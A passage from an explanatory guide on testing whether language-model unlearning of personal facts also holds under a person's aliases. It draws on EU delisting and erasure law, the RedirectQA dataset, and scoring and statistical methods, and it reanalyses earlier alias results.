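The last row matters because forgetting too much is also a failure. *FAME* (2025) points out that people may want a model to forget their contact details or employment history but keep other facts about them. Benchmarks that target everything about a person, such as TOFU, can't test this.

A tester should score different kinds of question separately. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, reports results for four families of question separately because forgetting under one kind doesn't imply forgetting under the others. Each name should likewise get its own score.

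### Delisting and erasure in European law

A similar choice between aims arose in European law before language models were an issue. In 2010 Mario Costeja González complained to Spain's data protection agency that a Google search for his name returned links to two 1998 pages of the newspaper *La Vanguardia*. The pages announced a real estate auction to recover social security debts, a matter that had been settled for years. He wanted the newspaper to remove or alter the pages and Google to stop showing them. The agency rejected his complaint against the newspaper, which had published the announcement on a ministry's orders, but upheld the one against Google.

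In *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a search engine may have to remove links from the results of a search on a person's name, even if the linked page was published lawfully and stays online. The court reasoned that searching for a name lets anyone assemble a profile of the person from scattered facts that would otherwise be very hard to connect. A person could claim that the information should "no longer be linked to his name by a list of results", but the claim can fail if the public has a stronger interest in the information, for example because of the person's role in public life.

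Lawyers call this delisting. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explains in *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) that delisted data stay on the source website and in the search engine's own index and cache. The board's factsheet *Search engine delisting* (2026) confirms that the page may still appear in searches for keywords other than the person's name. A search for the newspaper and the auction could therefore still lead to Costeja González.

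The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, concluded in its *Guidelines on the Implementation of the Court of Justice* (2014) that the right to delisting extends to different versions of a person's name, including family names and different spellings, because the ruling used the word "name" without further detail. It added that the authorities would also consider pseudonyms and nicknames if the person can show that they are linked to their real identity. So a developer who promised only the equivalent of delisting would still break that promise if the model answered under a known nickname.

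The right to erasure is broader. Article 17 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) entitles people to have "personal data concerning him or her" erased on any of six grounds, such as that the data are no longer necessary or were processed unlawfully. There are exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. The article doesn't mention names or searches, so in terms of Quine's distinction it is about the person *de re*.

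Delisting and erasure are not entirely separate in law, because the EDPB treats delisting as one application of Article 17. Search engines do have to erase data fully in exceptional cases, for example if they ignored a publisher's instructions not to index a page. But the two rights suggest different tests for a model. Under a standard like delisting, the model must not return the fact when given any of the person's names, but it may still return it when given a description of them. This is close to the condition $\forall n \in N(x)\; \neg K(n, F)$, which does not cover descriptions. A standard like erasure would also require that the model not return the fact when given a description.

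*What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) explains that a search engine refers to outside documents, so its operator can delist a result by deleting or changing an index entry. This doesn't work for a language model, which has absorbed the content. The French data protection authority, CNIL, says in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that people's rights apply to a model that contains personal data, as large language models trained on public sources generally do. But it accepts that retraining may be disproportionate to the request, and describes the available remedies, such as retraining and filters, as either very expensive and delicate or imperfect.

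CNIL prefers general rules against producing personal data over simple blacklists, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. Aliases are one good reason for that preference. A blacklist of names is essentially the string-matching filter that Thaker and colleagues built, and it fails when a user types a nickname that isn't on the list.

### Where to find other names

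For a private person, the best source of other names is the person who made the request. CNIL notes that people can supply information, such as an online pseudonym, to help a developer find their data, and that the developer may use it only to handle the request. It also recommends that developers of generative models have a procedure for querying the model with selected prompts to see what it has retained about someone. A list of the person's names is an obvious starting point for those prompts.

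For well-known people and organisations, public sources are usually enough to find other names. Wikidata, a free database of facts linked to Wikipedia, gives each entry a default name and a list of aliases. Wikipedia also has redirects, which are page titles that forward the reader to an article with another title, such as "NYT" to "The New York Times". Editors often label redirects by type, so a tester can pick out pseudonyms or birth names.

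Few researchers have used these lists to vary the subject of a question. In *UNIEDIT*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for model editing, which changes a fact in a model instead of removing it. Of the ten earlier editing benchmarks they compared, only one checked whether the new fact also appeared under the subject's aliases. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) left out subject aliases because testing them all would have taken too much computing. It also cautions that Wikidata's default names depend on language and culture and are sometimes debatable, so the default may not be the name the model knows best.

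The type of name affects what the test can show. "J M Coetzee" differs from "J. M. Coetzee" by only two full stops. If a model has forgotten a fact under one spelling but still gives it under the other, the unlearning was extremely shallow, but forgetting under both shows little. A pseudonym or birth name that shares no words with the usual name, such as "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" for Pelé, is a much harder test. Initialisms such as "NYT" also look very different from the full name, but models often fail on them even without unlearning.

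### Names that spoil the test

An alias that contains the usual name is useless for detecting surface-form unlearning. For example, David Guetta's full birth name is Pierre David Guetta. A model that has only learned to stop answering when it sees "David Guetta" will probably stop here too, and the tester will wrongly conclude that the fact is gone under a second name. Surnames and shortened names have a milder form of the same problem. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* includes shortened and partial names in its alias prompts, and these are worth scoring separately from stage names that share nothing with the original.

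An alias shared by two people can make a surviving fact look forgotten, or a forgotten fact look as if it survived. "MJ" can mean Michael Jordan or Michael Jackson, so a model that answers "singer" when asked what MJ does may still know that Jordan played basketball. If two people share both a name and an occupation, a right answer may be about the wrong person. Checking an alias against a list of main names removes the worst cases but can miss a nickname that somebody else also has.

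Some aliases give away the answer to the test question. Jackie Chan's birth name is Chan Kong-sang, and "Kong-sang" means "born in Hong Kong", so a model that had lost every fact about him could still guess where he was born. "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" is a poor choice for a question about Pelé's nationality because the name is plainly Portuguese and Brazil is the obvious guess. The name doesn't help with a question about his sport. Asking the same question about an invented person with a similar name can detect such hints. If the model gives the same answer, it can get that answer from the name alone. Facts that depend on the name a person was using, like the authorship of books by "Richard Bachman", are also best avoided.

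### RedirectQA

The remaining question is whether the model can answer under the alias before unlearning. The best evidence on how often models can't comes from RedirectQA, a dataset that Nishida and colleagues published in April 2026. They took facts from Wikidata and varied the name of each fact's subject using Wikipedia's redirects, keeping the relation and the correct answer the same.

The dataset contains 14,672 facts of 16 types, such as occupation and place of birth. It has 15,888 name pairs, each made up of a Wikipedia article title (the canonical name) and one redirect. Of the redirects, 8,667 are alternative names or abbreviations, 4,928 are spelling variants and 2,884 are typical errors such as "Christian Ronaldo" (a few belong to more than one type). Nishida and colleagues asked each question in two wordings, for a total of 61,120 questions.

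They kept only redirects in 33 labelled categories that clearly concern naming, because a redirect isn't always another name for the same thing. The title of a book, for example, may forward to the article about its author. They also left out facts whose subject shared its main name with another Wikidata entry, and redirects that matched another entry's main name. But they were studying memory in general, so they had no reason to exclude names that overlap with the canonical name. A tester who borrows the dataset for unlearning should check its 977 redirects from surnames and 517 from long names for this overlap. Its 374 pseudonyms and 1,029 birth names are more promising.

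The 13 models ranged from Pythia with 410 million parameters to OLMo 2 with 32 billion, and also included Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-4o-mini. Each question came after 15 solved examples that used canonical names and covered other kinds of fact. An answer counted as correct if it contained any accepted name for the right answer.

All the models sometimes got a fact right under one name and wrong under the other. They were most consistent on spelling variants and much less consistent on alternative names and abbreviations, with typical errors generally in between. Among alternative names, initialisms were especially hard, while long names caused less trouble. Nishida and colleagues suggest that some long names keep words that help the model, which makes such names suspect in an alias test. Larger models in the same family tended to be more consistent, though not always. Rewording the questions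 left the pattern largely unchanged.

Four examples from Pythia-12B show the range:

| Canonical name | Other name | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Guetta | Jack Back | occupation | DJ (right), actor (wrong) |
| José García Castro | Pepillo II | sport | baseball (wrong), soccer (right) |
| J. M. Coetzee | J M Coetzee | city of birth | Cape Town (right), Cape Town (right) |
| Stan Coveleski | Stan Covaleski | occupation | baseball player (right), actor (wrong) |

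Suppose a developer wanted this model to forget what sport Pepillo II played, and trained and tested it using the name "José García Castro". The model would get a perfect score for forgetting even without training, because it never gave the right answer under that name, and it would still say "soccer" for Pepillo II. The original model therefore has to pass the check under both the usual name and the alias.

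None of these models is comparable to the leading models of late 2026, which may be more consistent. A tester has to run the check on the model she is going to change.

### Asking whether the names co-refer

A model can answer "DJ" for both David Guetta and Jack Back without knowing that they are the same man. It may have learned about each name from separate pages, much as Lois Lane knows things about Superman and Clark Kent without connecting the two. If so, it isn't surprising that unlearning the fact under one name leaves it intact under the other. The person who requested the unlearning still has reason to complain, but the developer learns something different about her method than she would if the original model had known that both names belonged to one man.

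The tester should also ask the model whether Jack Back is David Guetta. This must be done in a separate conversation, because the question links the two names and could help the model answer later questions. Asking again after unlearning is also useful. If the model's answer changes from yes to no, the training may have broken the link between the names without removing the fact.

Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" For each true pair of names they made two false ones, one by changing a random character in a name and the other by substituting a similar but different subject. The model said yes to 33.4% of the true pairs and 28.9% of the false ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true pairs and on false pairs, was 0.522, and guessing would give 0.5.

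This doesn't show that Pythia-12B takes the names to refer to different things. It accepted just 30.5% of true spelling variants, the type on which models' factual answers were most consistent. Its balanced accuracy was similar for initialisms and long names, though results for the two differed considerably on the factual questions. The model had no training in following instructions, so it may just be bad at yes-or-no questions like these. Some of the false pairs also differed by a single character, so they looked a lot like the misspellings it was supposed to accept. A tester should therefore include false pairs, and give little weight to the answers of a model that can't tell them from true ones. She also shouldn't drop a fact merely because the model denies that two names refer to the same thing, since it may still answer questions about the fact correctly under both names.

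### How often the model has read each name

If a model learns each name's facts separately, its accuracy on Jack Back should depend on how often "Jack Back" occurs in the training text, not on how often "David Guetta" does. Nishida and colleagues could check this for ten of the models, whose training data are public. Using software that links names in a text to Wikipedia articles, they counted how often each subject occurred under any name (the entity frequency) and how often it occurred under the name in the question (the name frequency). They kept only names that the software had found at least once, which left somewhat over 4,000 of the 30,560 combinations of fact and name.

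The two frequencies tend to rise together, so ordinary correlations can't separate their effects. A partial correlation can. It measures how far two quantities $X$ and $Y$ vary together once the part that a third quantity $Z$ predicts has been taken out of both:

$$\rho(X, Y \mid Z) = \frac{\rho_{XY} - \rho_{XZ}\,\rho_{YZ}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{XZ}^2)(1-\rho_{YZ}^2)}}$$

In this case $Y$ is accuracy, $X$ is the logarithm of one frequency and $Z$ is the logarithm of the other. The results for Pythia-12B and the largest OLMo 2 model were as follows:

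| Questions asked under | Model | Entity frequency, holding name frequency fixed | Name frequency, holding entity frequency fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical name | Pythia-12B | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Canonical name | OLMo 2 32B | 0.113 | −0.032 |
| Other name | Pythia-12B | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| Other name | OLMo 2 32B | 0.065 | 0.114 |

For questions that used the canonical name, that name's frequency added almost nothing to the prediction of accuracy in most of the ten models once entity frequency was known. For questions that used other names, entity frequency had a positive partial correlation with accuracy in every model, from 0.065 to 0.151. The partial correlation for name frequency ranged from 0.033 to 0.114, though in two models it was too small to distinguish from zero. Leaving out names that occurred ten times or fewer didn't remove the effect of entity frequency.

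Training on text that uses one name for a person seems to help a model answer questions that use another. Nishida and colleagues conclude that factual memory is neither tied to single names nor independent of them. The effect is weak, since a partial correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the remaining variation in accuracy. Entity frequency might also partly reflect something else, such as famous people having more predictable facts. Frequencies alone can't show how a model gets from a name to a fact.

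Well-known subjects whose aliases occur often in ordinary text are the better choice, because obscure aliases of obscure people will mostly fail the check.

### Failures that were there before

The paper's preliminary test gives the clearest idea of how much this check matters. It used Pythia-12B and PopQA, an older set of factual questions, to which Nishida and colleagues added redirects in a similar way. The 14,489 name pairs came out like this:

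| | Right under canonical name | Wrong under canonical name |
|---|---|---|
| Right under other name | 4,285 | 608 |
| Wrong under other name | 2,821 | 6,775 |

The two inconsistent cells, with 2,821 and 608 pairs, make up the 23.7%. That figure understates the problem for an alias test, because nearly half of all the pairs count as consistent only because the model got both questions wrong. A tester would start from facts the model is known to have, which are the 7,106 pairs in the left-hand column. The model failed under the other name in 2,821 of these, or about 40%.

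Suppose a tester checks the original model only under the canonical name, runs an unlearning method that does nothing, and then asks under the other names. The method would seem to have removed about 40% of the facts under names it was never trained on. A failure under an alias after unlearning is not evidence that the method worked if the model already failed under that alias before. The tester therefore has to keep only the 4,285 pairs that the original model answered correctly under both names. These are about 60% of the 7,106 pairs she started with and about 30% of all 14,489, so she needs a long list of candidates. The survival rate likewise counts only facts that the model answered correctly before unlearning.

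A single right answer may also be luck, especially for questions about things like occupation, where a few answers are very common. CNIL cautions that a model's output about a person may come from general patterns rather than anything it memorised about them. Asking each question in two or more wordings and requiring a right answer each time removes many of these lucky answers.

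## Asking under each name and scoring the answers

Once the tester has a list of facts that the original model can state under both names, she unlearns them using only the usual name. She then asks about each fact again under both names and measures how much is left under each. She also needs the same results for people the unlearning was not supposed to affect.

### Matched questions

The two questions about a fact should differ only in the subject's name, because a change of wording can alter the result by itself. For example, "What is David Guetta's occupation?" should be paired with "What is Jack Back's occupation?" rather than "What does Jack Back do for a living?" In one example from *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), an unlearned model gave the right answer a probability of 0.83 when the request began with "Tell me" and 0.62 when it was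 a reordered question about the same author.

*Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) applies the same design to models that accept images. Its benchmark has two questions with the same meaning about each fact, one that names the subject and one that shows a picture. The prompts in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* are less closely matched. One alias prompt asks for music-trivia clues about the target, while a prompt that hides the name describes a pop singer with re-recorded albums. A difference between their scores could come from the task as much as from the name.

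Everything around the question should stay the same too, including the instructions, any solved examples and the length limit. Each question needs its own conversation, since an earlier question about David Guetta could help the model with a later one about Jack Back. If the tester requires right answers to two wordings of a question, she has to apply that rule under both names, before and after unlearning.

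### Controls and guesses

Unlearning can damage a model generally, so that it forgets facts about everybody. To measure this, the tester asks the same kinds of questions about a control group of people not mentioned in the forget set. These people also need aliases, and the original model must have known the facts about them under both names.

Control people should not appear in the retain set either, because the training protects the facts there and would hide some of the damage. Close associates of the target are also a poor choice. A singer who often worked with Guetta might lose facts because of that connection, which would make the general damage look worse than it was. Averaged over the twelve methods that Shah and colleagues tested, the models answered 62% of questions about facts one step from the target and 68% of those two steps away.

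Some correct answers after unlearning are guesses. When the facts are about invented people, as in TOFU, the tester can measure how often guesses succeed by training a model that never saw the facts and asking it the same questions. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) did this on TOFU in *Leak@k* and found that a single random answer from such a model counted as correct about 17% of the time. An unlearned model with the same score may have retained none of the facts.

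Skow and colleagues build this baseline into their score. Let $p_F$, $p_U$ and $p_O$ be the average probability that the original, unlearned and never-trained models give to the right answers. The share of the knowledge that remains is then

$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_F - p_O}$$

For example, if the three probabilities are 0.90, 0.40 and 0.20, $R$ is about 0.29. Dividing 0.40 by 0.90 would suggest that 44% remained. A negative $R$ means the model does worse than one that never saw the facts. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) counts this as a fault because the unlearned model then behaves differently from a retrained one.

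For real people, there is rarely a model that was never trained on information about them. The tester can instead ask about invented people with similar names, or calculate the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer. If the answer to 60 of 200 questions is "singer", always answering "singer" would score 30%.

### Four ways to score an answer

The simplest method is to let the model answer freely and check whether the right answer appears in its reply. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* first converts the answer and the reply to the same letter case, strips surrounding quotation marks and final punctuation, and then looks for one string inside the other. This works for most names and places but can go wrong with short answers. The answer "DJ" would match a reply containing "adjust" but not one containing "disc jockey". Searching for whole words and accepting synonyms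 fixes both problems. A reply such as "He is not a DJ" would still match, so a person or a second model has to mark it wrong.

Some researchers measure word overlap instead. *Opt-Out* (2024) uses ROUGE-L recall, which finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the correct answer and the reply, and divides its length by the length of the correct answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues point out that TOFU's correct answers are full sentences in which only a few words contain the fact, so a wrong reply can score highly. The problem is worse in an alias test because the name also counts towards the overlap. If the correct answer is "David Guetta is a French DJ", the wrong reply "David Guetta is a French actor" scores 5 out of 6, but the right reply "Jack Back is a French DJ" scores only 4. A tester should therefore compare short answers that leave out the subject's name.

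If the model refuses to answer, its free answer also can't show whether it still knows the fact, so the tester needs the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Longer answers have lower probabilities, so researchers usually adjust for length by taking $P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}$, where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in answer $a$ to question $q$. The original model may have been less sure of the fact under the alias, so the tester needs to compare the probabilities before and after unlearning separately for each name. For example, if the probability of "DJ" drops from 0.9 to 0.3 for David Guetta and from 0.6 to 0.3 for Jack Back, it has fallen by two thirds under the first name and by half under the second.

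A fact may survive even when the right answer has a low probability, because every other answer may be even less likely. The truth ratio compares them by dividing the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of the right one, worded in a way that the model has not trained on. If "DJ" has a probability of 0.02 and the wrong occupations average 0.001, the ratio is 0.05. The right answer is then still 20 times as likely as the average wrong one, even though the model would rarely give it.

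Dorna and colleagues checked how well such scores detect knowledge. They trained 30 models on a set of TOFU facts and 30 without them, then calculated how often a model with the facts would score higher than one without. With a useless score, this would happen half the time. The figure was 0.79 for word overlap, 0.82 for plain probability, 0.92 for extraction strength and 0.95 for the truth ratio. Extraction strength measures how little of the answer the tester has to supply before the model completes the rest, so it is of little use for one-word answers. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) repeated the check on groups of the same size and got similar figures, including 0.95 for the truth ratio. Neither check compared scores under different names.

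Multiple choice can reveal knowledge that the model would not produce unaided. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) reports that one kind of refusal training reduced the probability of the right answer by 58% for plain questions and 34% for fill-in-the-blank questions, but by only 5% for multiple choice, where the right answer is just a letter. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score of 40% corresponds to knowing about 20% of the answers, since $(0.40 - 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20$.

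A score near 25% can also be misleading. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested a model trained with NPO on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and it scored a steady 26%. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and when they asked for free answers, it produced gibberish. The model had largely stopped answering the questions, so its 26% is not good evidence that it had compared the options and could not distinguish the correct one.

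All these methods can miss an answer that the model gives only occasionally. Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the likeliest next token, but deployed models usually choose among likely tokens at random. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, showed that greedy answers can wrongly suggest that unlearning succeeded. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore collected 200 random answers to each question. If $c$ of $n$ answers are right, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right is

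$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 4 of 200 sampled answers are right, the estimated chance of getting at least one right answer in 64 attempts is about 79%, although greedy decoding would probably never produce the right answer.

Repeated attempts produce more lucky guesses. With 128 attempts at each TOFU question, the never-trained model got at least one right answer for 62% of them, compared with 75% for a model that had undergone NPO. The unlearned model therefore needs to be compared with a baseline given the same number of attempts. For questions about occupation, where a few answers are correct for most people, a large number of attempts is probably not worth the trouble.

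Free-form answers are the best basis for the main score because they show what a user would see and give a yes or no for each fact. Probability and repeated sampling are most useful for checking facts that seem to be gone.

### The name in the question and the name in the answer

An alias in a question tests something different from an alias in an answer. "What is Jack Back's occupation?" uses the alias to test whether the model can recall the fact when given that name. "Who wrote *The Shining*?" doesn't name the author, but the model might reply "Stephen Edwin King". The alias probes that Shah and colleagues describe include this second kind, which can catch a model that has stopped saying "Stephen King" but still identifies him by his full name.

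Fair scoring includes accepting several names for the same answer, as Nishida and colleagues did. A person born in Mumbai was also born in Bombay, so both should count. If the tester accepts only "Mumbai", a model that switches to "Bombay" after unlearning could seem to have forgotten the fact.

Results can depend a good deal on whether the other name appears in the question or has to be given as the answer. Skow and colleagues trained models on facts in one language and tested them in others. The probability of the right answer rose by 0.47 on average when only the question was in another language, but by 0.09 when the answer had to be in that language too. The difference may not be the same for names within one language, but a tester who combines both kinds of question in one score can't measure it.

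### The survival rate for each name

Let $K$ be the set of facts that the original model answered correctly under both names. For each fact $f$ in $K$, let $c_n(f)$ be 1 if the unlearned model answers correctly under name $n$, and 0 if it doesn't. The survival rate for that name is

$$S_n = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{f \in K} c_n(f)$$

The control group has its own survival rate, $C_n$, for each type of name. Dividing $S_n$ by this rate gives the adjusted rate, $A_n = S_n / C_n$. The usual name and the alias need separate control rates because general damage may affect less common names more.

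An invented example shows how this works. A tester collects 200 facts about 20 people, and the original model knows 110 of them under both names. After unlearning, the results are as follows:

| Invented results | Usual name | Alias |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the model knew under both names | 110 | 110 |
| Still correct after unlearning | 11 | 55 |
| Survival rate | 10% | 50% |
| Control group's survival rate | 90% | 80% |
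| Adjusted survival rate | about 11% | about 63% |

The adjusted gap is about 51 points. The unlearning looks fairly successful under the usual name, but well over half of the knowledge that general damage would have spared is still available under the alias. Only 11 facts survived under the usual name, so at least 44 must have survived under the alias alone.

Without the restriction to $K$, the gap between the two names looks much smaller. Suppose the unlearned model answers 18 of all 200 questions correctly (9%) under the usual name and 60 (30%) under the alias, a gap of only 21 points. The 90 facts outside $K$ pull both scores down because they contribute only 7 of the correct answers under the usual name and 5 under the alias.

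The division assumes that general damage destroys the same share of the target facts as of the control facts. This assumption is rough, and relying on it is riskier when the control rate is low. At a control rate of 20%, a one-point error in the survival rate becomes a five-point error in the adjusted rate. A model with that much damage is useless anyway, and Dorna and colleagues left out models that had lost more than 20% of their general performance when they tested their scores for robustness.

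Guessing needs a separate correction. Because the original model got every fact in $K$ right, the formula from Skow and colleagues, written in terms of accuracy, becomes $(S_n - g)/(1 - g)$, where $g$ is the never-trained model's score on the same facts. If $g$ were 6% under both names, the unadjusted rates of 10% and 50% would fall to about 4% and 47%. This correction lowers the rates while the control group's correction raises them, so publishing the raw counts and showing each correction separately is clearer.

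When comparing two unlearning methods, testers should stop each one at the same survival rate under the usual name. A method stopped very early will leave facts intact under every name, and one that has gone too far may produce nonsense under every name. Skow and colleagues take a similar approach with languages. They stop each method once it has removed about 95% of the knowledge in the languages used for unlearning, then compare what is left in other languages.

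### How certain the gap is

The 110 facts in the example are not independent pieces of evidence. The model may answer every question about Jack Back or miss them all, depending on whether it still recognises him after unlearning. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example from DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping made the standard error (the usual measure of how far a result might be off by chance) about three times as large.

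In the invented example, the 50% survival rate under the alias would be uncertain by about 9 points either way if the facts were independent. If each person had the same number of facts, and each person's facts all survived or disappeared together, the test would have only 20 independent observations and the uncertainty would be about 22 points. The actual uncertainty is probably between these two figures.

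For the unadjusted gap of 40 points, Miller's formula for paired results gives the standard error directly. Let $d_f$ be $c_n(f)$ for the alias minus $c_n(f)$ for the usual name, let $\bar{d}$ be the average of these differences, and let $K_p$ be the facts in $K$ about person $p$. Then

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sqrt{\sum_p \Big(\sum_{f \in K_p} (d_f - \bar{d})\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum adds up one person's facts before squaring, so facts that survive or disappear together increase the result.

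The adjusted gap involves two divisions, so resampling is an easier way to get its interval. The tester draws 20 people at random from the 20 targets, allowing the same person to come up more than once, and takes all of each person's facts under both names. She does the same for the control people, then recalculates both adjusted rates and the gap. She repeats this several thousand times and uses the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps as her interval. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that resamples whole groups this way, though the tester would have to add the division by the control rate herself.

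Twenty people is still a small sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests where they knew the right answer and found that ordinary and resampled intervals were usually too narrow. With grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups was reliable at all the sizes they tried. Resampling also fails when no facts survive under the usual name, because every resample then gives 0% and the interval has no width. A Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, avoids this. If none of 20 people has a surviving fact, its upper limit is about 16%.

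A gap of 51 points would probably survive all this, but a gap of 10 points between two unlearning methods might not. The risk of a chance result also grows with the number of comparisons. Chandrahas reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on a test of 14,042 questions. After correcting for all 36 pairwise comparisons, he could not tell the two models apart in three of the eight pairs that were adjacent in the ranking.

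### Does the model still connect the names?

The tester repeats the question "Is Jack Back the same person as David Guetta?", along with the false pairs she used before, to see whether the unlearning broke the link between the names. Because this question contains the usual name, a model trained to refuse questions about David Guetta may refuse it too. The tester lists refusals separately instead of counting them as "no".

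The table below applies to facts that the original model gave under both names but the unlearned model no longer gives under the usual name. It applies only if the original model also identified the two names as referring to the same thing.

| | Fact survives under the alias | Fact doesn't survive under the alias |
|---|---|---|
| **Model still says the names co-refer** | The unlearning blocked the usual name | The fact may really be gone |
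| **Model now denies it** | The unlearning separated the names | The fact may be gone, or the model may no longer recognise the alias |

In the top left cell, the model's answers identify Jack Back as David Guetta and as a DJ, but they don't identify David Guetta as a DJ. Lois Lane's ignorance is no longer a good comparison, since the model can produce the kind of identity she was missing. This is the clearest case of surface-form unlearning. Anyone who knows the alias can get the answer by using it, and the model might supply the alias.

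The top right cell is the best result for a developer who wanted to remove only Guetta's occupation. The model still links the two names, which would let it carry the fact from one to the other, but it fails under both. The tester should still check the probability of "DJ" under the alias, because refusal training could have spread to that name. If the developer wanted to remove everything about Guetta, this result is a partial failure, because his use of the name Jack Back is also a fact about him.

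In the bottom left cell, the model is now much more like Lois, because it has kept the fact under one name and lost the connection to the other. The developer may have stopped people from learning Guetta's occupation by asking the model about "Guetta", but the model still gives it to anyone who asks about Jack Back. The unlearning failed by a *de re* standard, which ignores the choice of name. Adding the alias to the forget set might fix this leak, but other names would need testing too.

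The bottom right cell is harder to interpret. The fact may be gone, or the model may no longer recognise "Jack Back" as Guetta, in which case questions using that name can't show what it still knows about him. If the developer wanted to remove one fact, the tester can use the alias to ask about a different fact that the model should have kept, such as Guetta's nationality. A correct answer shows that the model still recognises the name, which makes it more likely that the fact is gone. If the model also denies true pairs of names for the control people, general damage is the more likely explanation. A developer who wanted to remove Guetta entirely would expect this cell, but it is weaker evidence of removal than it seems.

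### False passes

A false pass occurs when the model seems to have forgotten a fact it still has. A refusal counts as a missing answer in the survival rate, but checking the probabilities or offering a choice of answers can show that the model still has the fact.

A model that produces gibberish also passes falsely, because it doesn't give right answers either. Dividing by the control rate helps only if the model produces nonsense about everyone, and some models do so mainly when the target's name appears. The tester should record whether each reply is right, wrong, a refusal or nonsense. Skow and colleagues did this and found that one change to a Llama model's training cut full disclosures from 32% to 26%, which alone would have looked like an improvement, but raised gibberish from 6% to 18%.

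An alias that the model never knew also produces a false pass, so the survival rate excludes such facts. An alias in the forget set is a less obvious problem. If the training included questions about Jack Back, a wrong answer under that name shows only that the method works on names used in training. This can easily happen when a model writes its own forget set, as RWKU permits, so the tester should search the training text for every alias she plans to use.

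### False failures

Guessable answers have the opposite effect, making a forgotten fact look as if it had survived. Results from the never-trained model or the invented people show roughly how often this happens. Facts with many possible answers, such as dates of birth, are safer to test because they are harder to guess.

The forget set can also cause a failure that is weak evidence about the method. A passage might begin "David Guetta, also known as Jack Back", and training against it could weaken the link between the names while leaving the model able to give his occupation when asked about Jack Back. The leak would be real, but the developer should repeat the unlearning without that passage before concluding that the method can't remove a fact under a second name. She should also check that the retain set doesn't state the fact under the alias.

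## Results when one name replaces another

In *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested seven unlearning methods by changing only the name in the questions. They found that most of the methods worked about as well under the second name. But the test covered only nine people, and they reported no check that the original model could answer under the aliases.

### Nine people and their aliases

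Liu and colleagues worked with Llama-2-7B-chat and 100 real people who are not especially famous, such as the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach. Each person's Wikipedia page served as the forget set. The researchers used GPT-4 to generate aliases, checked them by hand, and found that only nine people had an alias. One of them was José Batlle y Ordóñez, a former president of Uruguay, who also went by Pepe Batlle. The researchers then put the aliases into their existing questions about these nine people.

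Their score, unlearning efficacy, runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means that the model gave away less. It combines two measures: how little the reply overlaps with the correct answer, and how well the reply protects the facts in GPT-4's judgement. The results were as follows:

| Method | Usual name | Alias | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 90.13 | 89.72 | −0.41 |
| NPO | 77.29 | 77.63 | +0.34 |
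| Training on the model's own refusals | 85.63 | 82.83 | −2.80 |
| Deliberate imagination | 85.67 | 85.28 | −0.39 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 72.16 | 86.19 | +14.03 |
| Improved version, one replacement name | 85.95 | 89.06 | +3.11 |
| Improved version, 20 replacement names | 84.13 | 88.90 | +4.77 |

Deliberate imagination trains the model to assign a lower probability to each original word of the forget set. Who's Harry Potter trains it to continue a text about the target as if the text were about somebody else. The last two rows are Liu and colleagues' own improvements on that method. No method lost more than three points under the alias, and four of the seven did better. Liu and colleagues concluded that most methods are robust to a change of name.

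### Did the original model know the aliases?

Liu and colleagues checked what the model knew, but only under the usual names. GPT-4 wrote up to 20 questions about each person, each using the person's full name. The researchers kept a question only if Llama-2-7B-chat answered it correctly before unlearning, and kept a person only if at least four questions passed. They substituted the aliases afterwards and reported no score for the original model on the new versions. Any alias the model never knew would therefore raise the unlearning score.

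A made-up example shows how much this could hide. Suppose the original model answers every question correctly under the usual name but only 60% under the alias, about the share Nishida and colleagues found for Pythia-12B. Unlearning then removes 70% of the facts under the usual name but only half of those the model knew under the alias. The changed model gets 30% of the questions right under either name, so unlearning seems to work equally well for both, even though a larger share of what the model knew under the alias has survived.

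The result for Who's Harry Potter suggests that something like this happened. Training on text that mostly uses one name has no obvious reason to remove more facts under another. A simpler explanation is that the original model already failed many of the alias questions. The result could also be due to chance, since the nine people probably account for only about 43 questions, based on the average for all 100 people. The full names may also have given better clues for guessing answers such as a nationality.

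The choice of people makes the missing check more worrying. Liu and colleagues left out anyone whose Wikipedia page had 2,000 or more views a month, because facts about celebrities are spread across too many documents to remove cleanly. That makes sense for unlearning, but a model is less likely to know an obscure person's nickname than a celebrity's.

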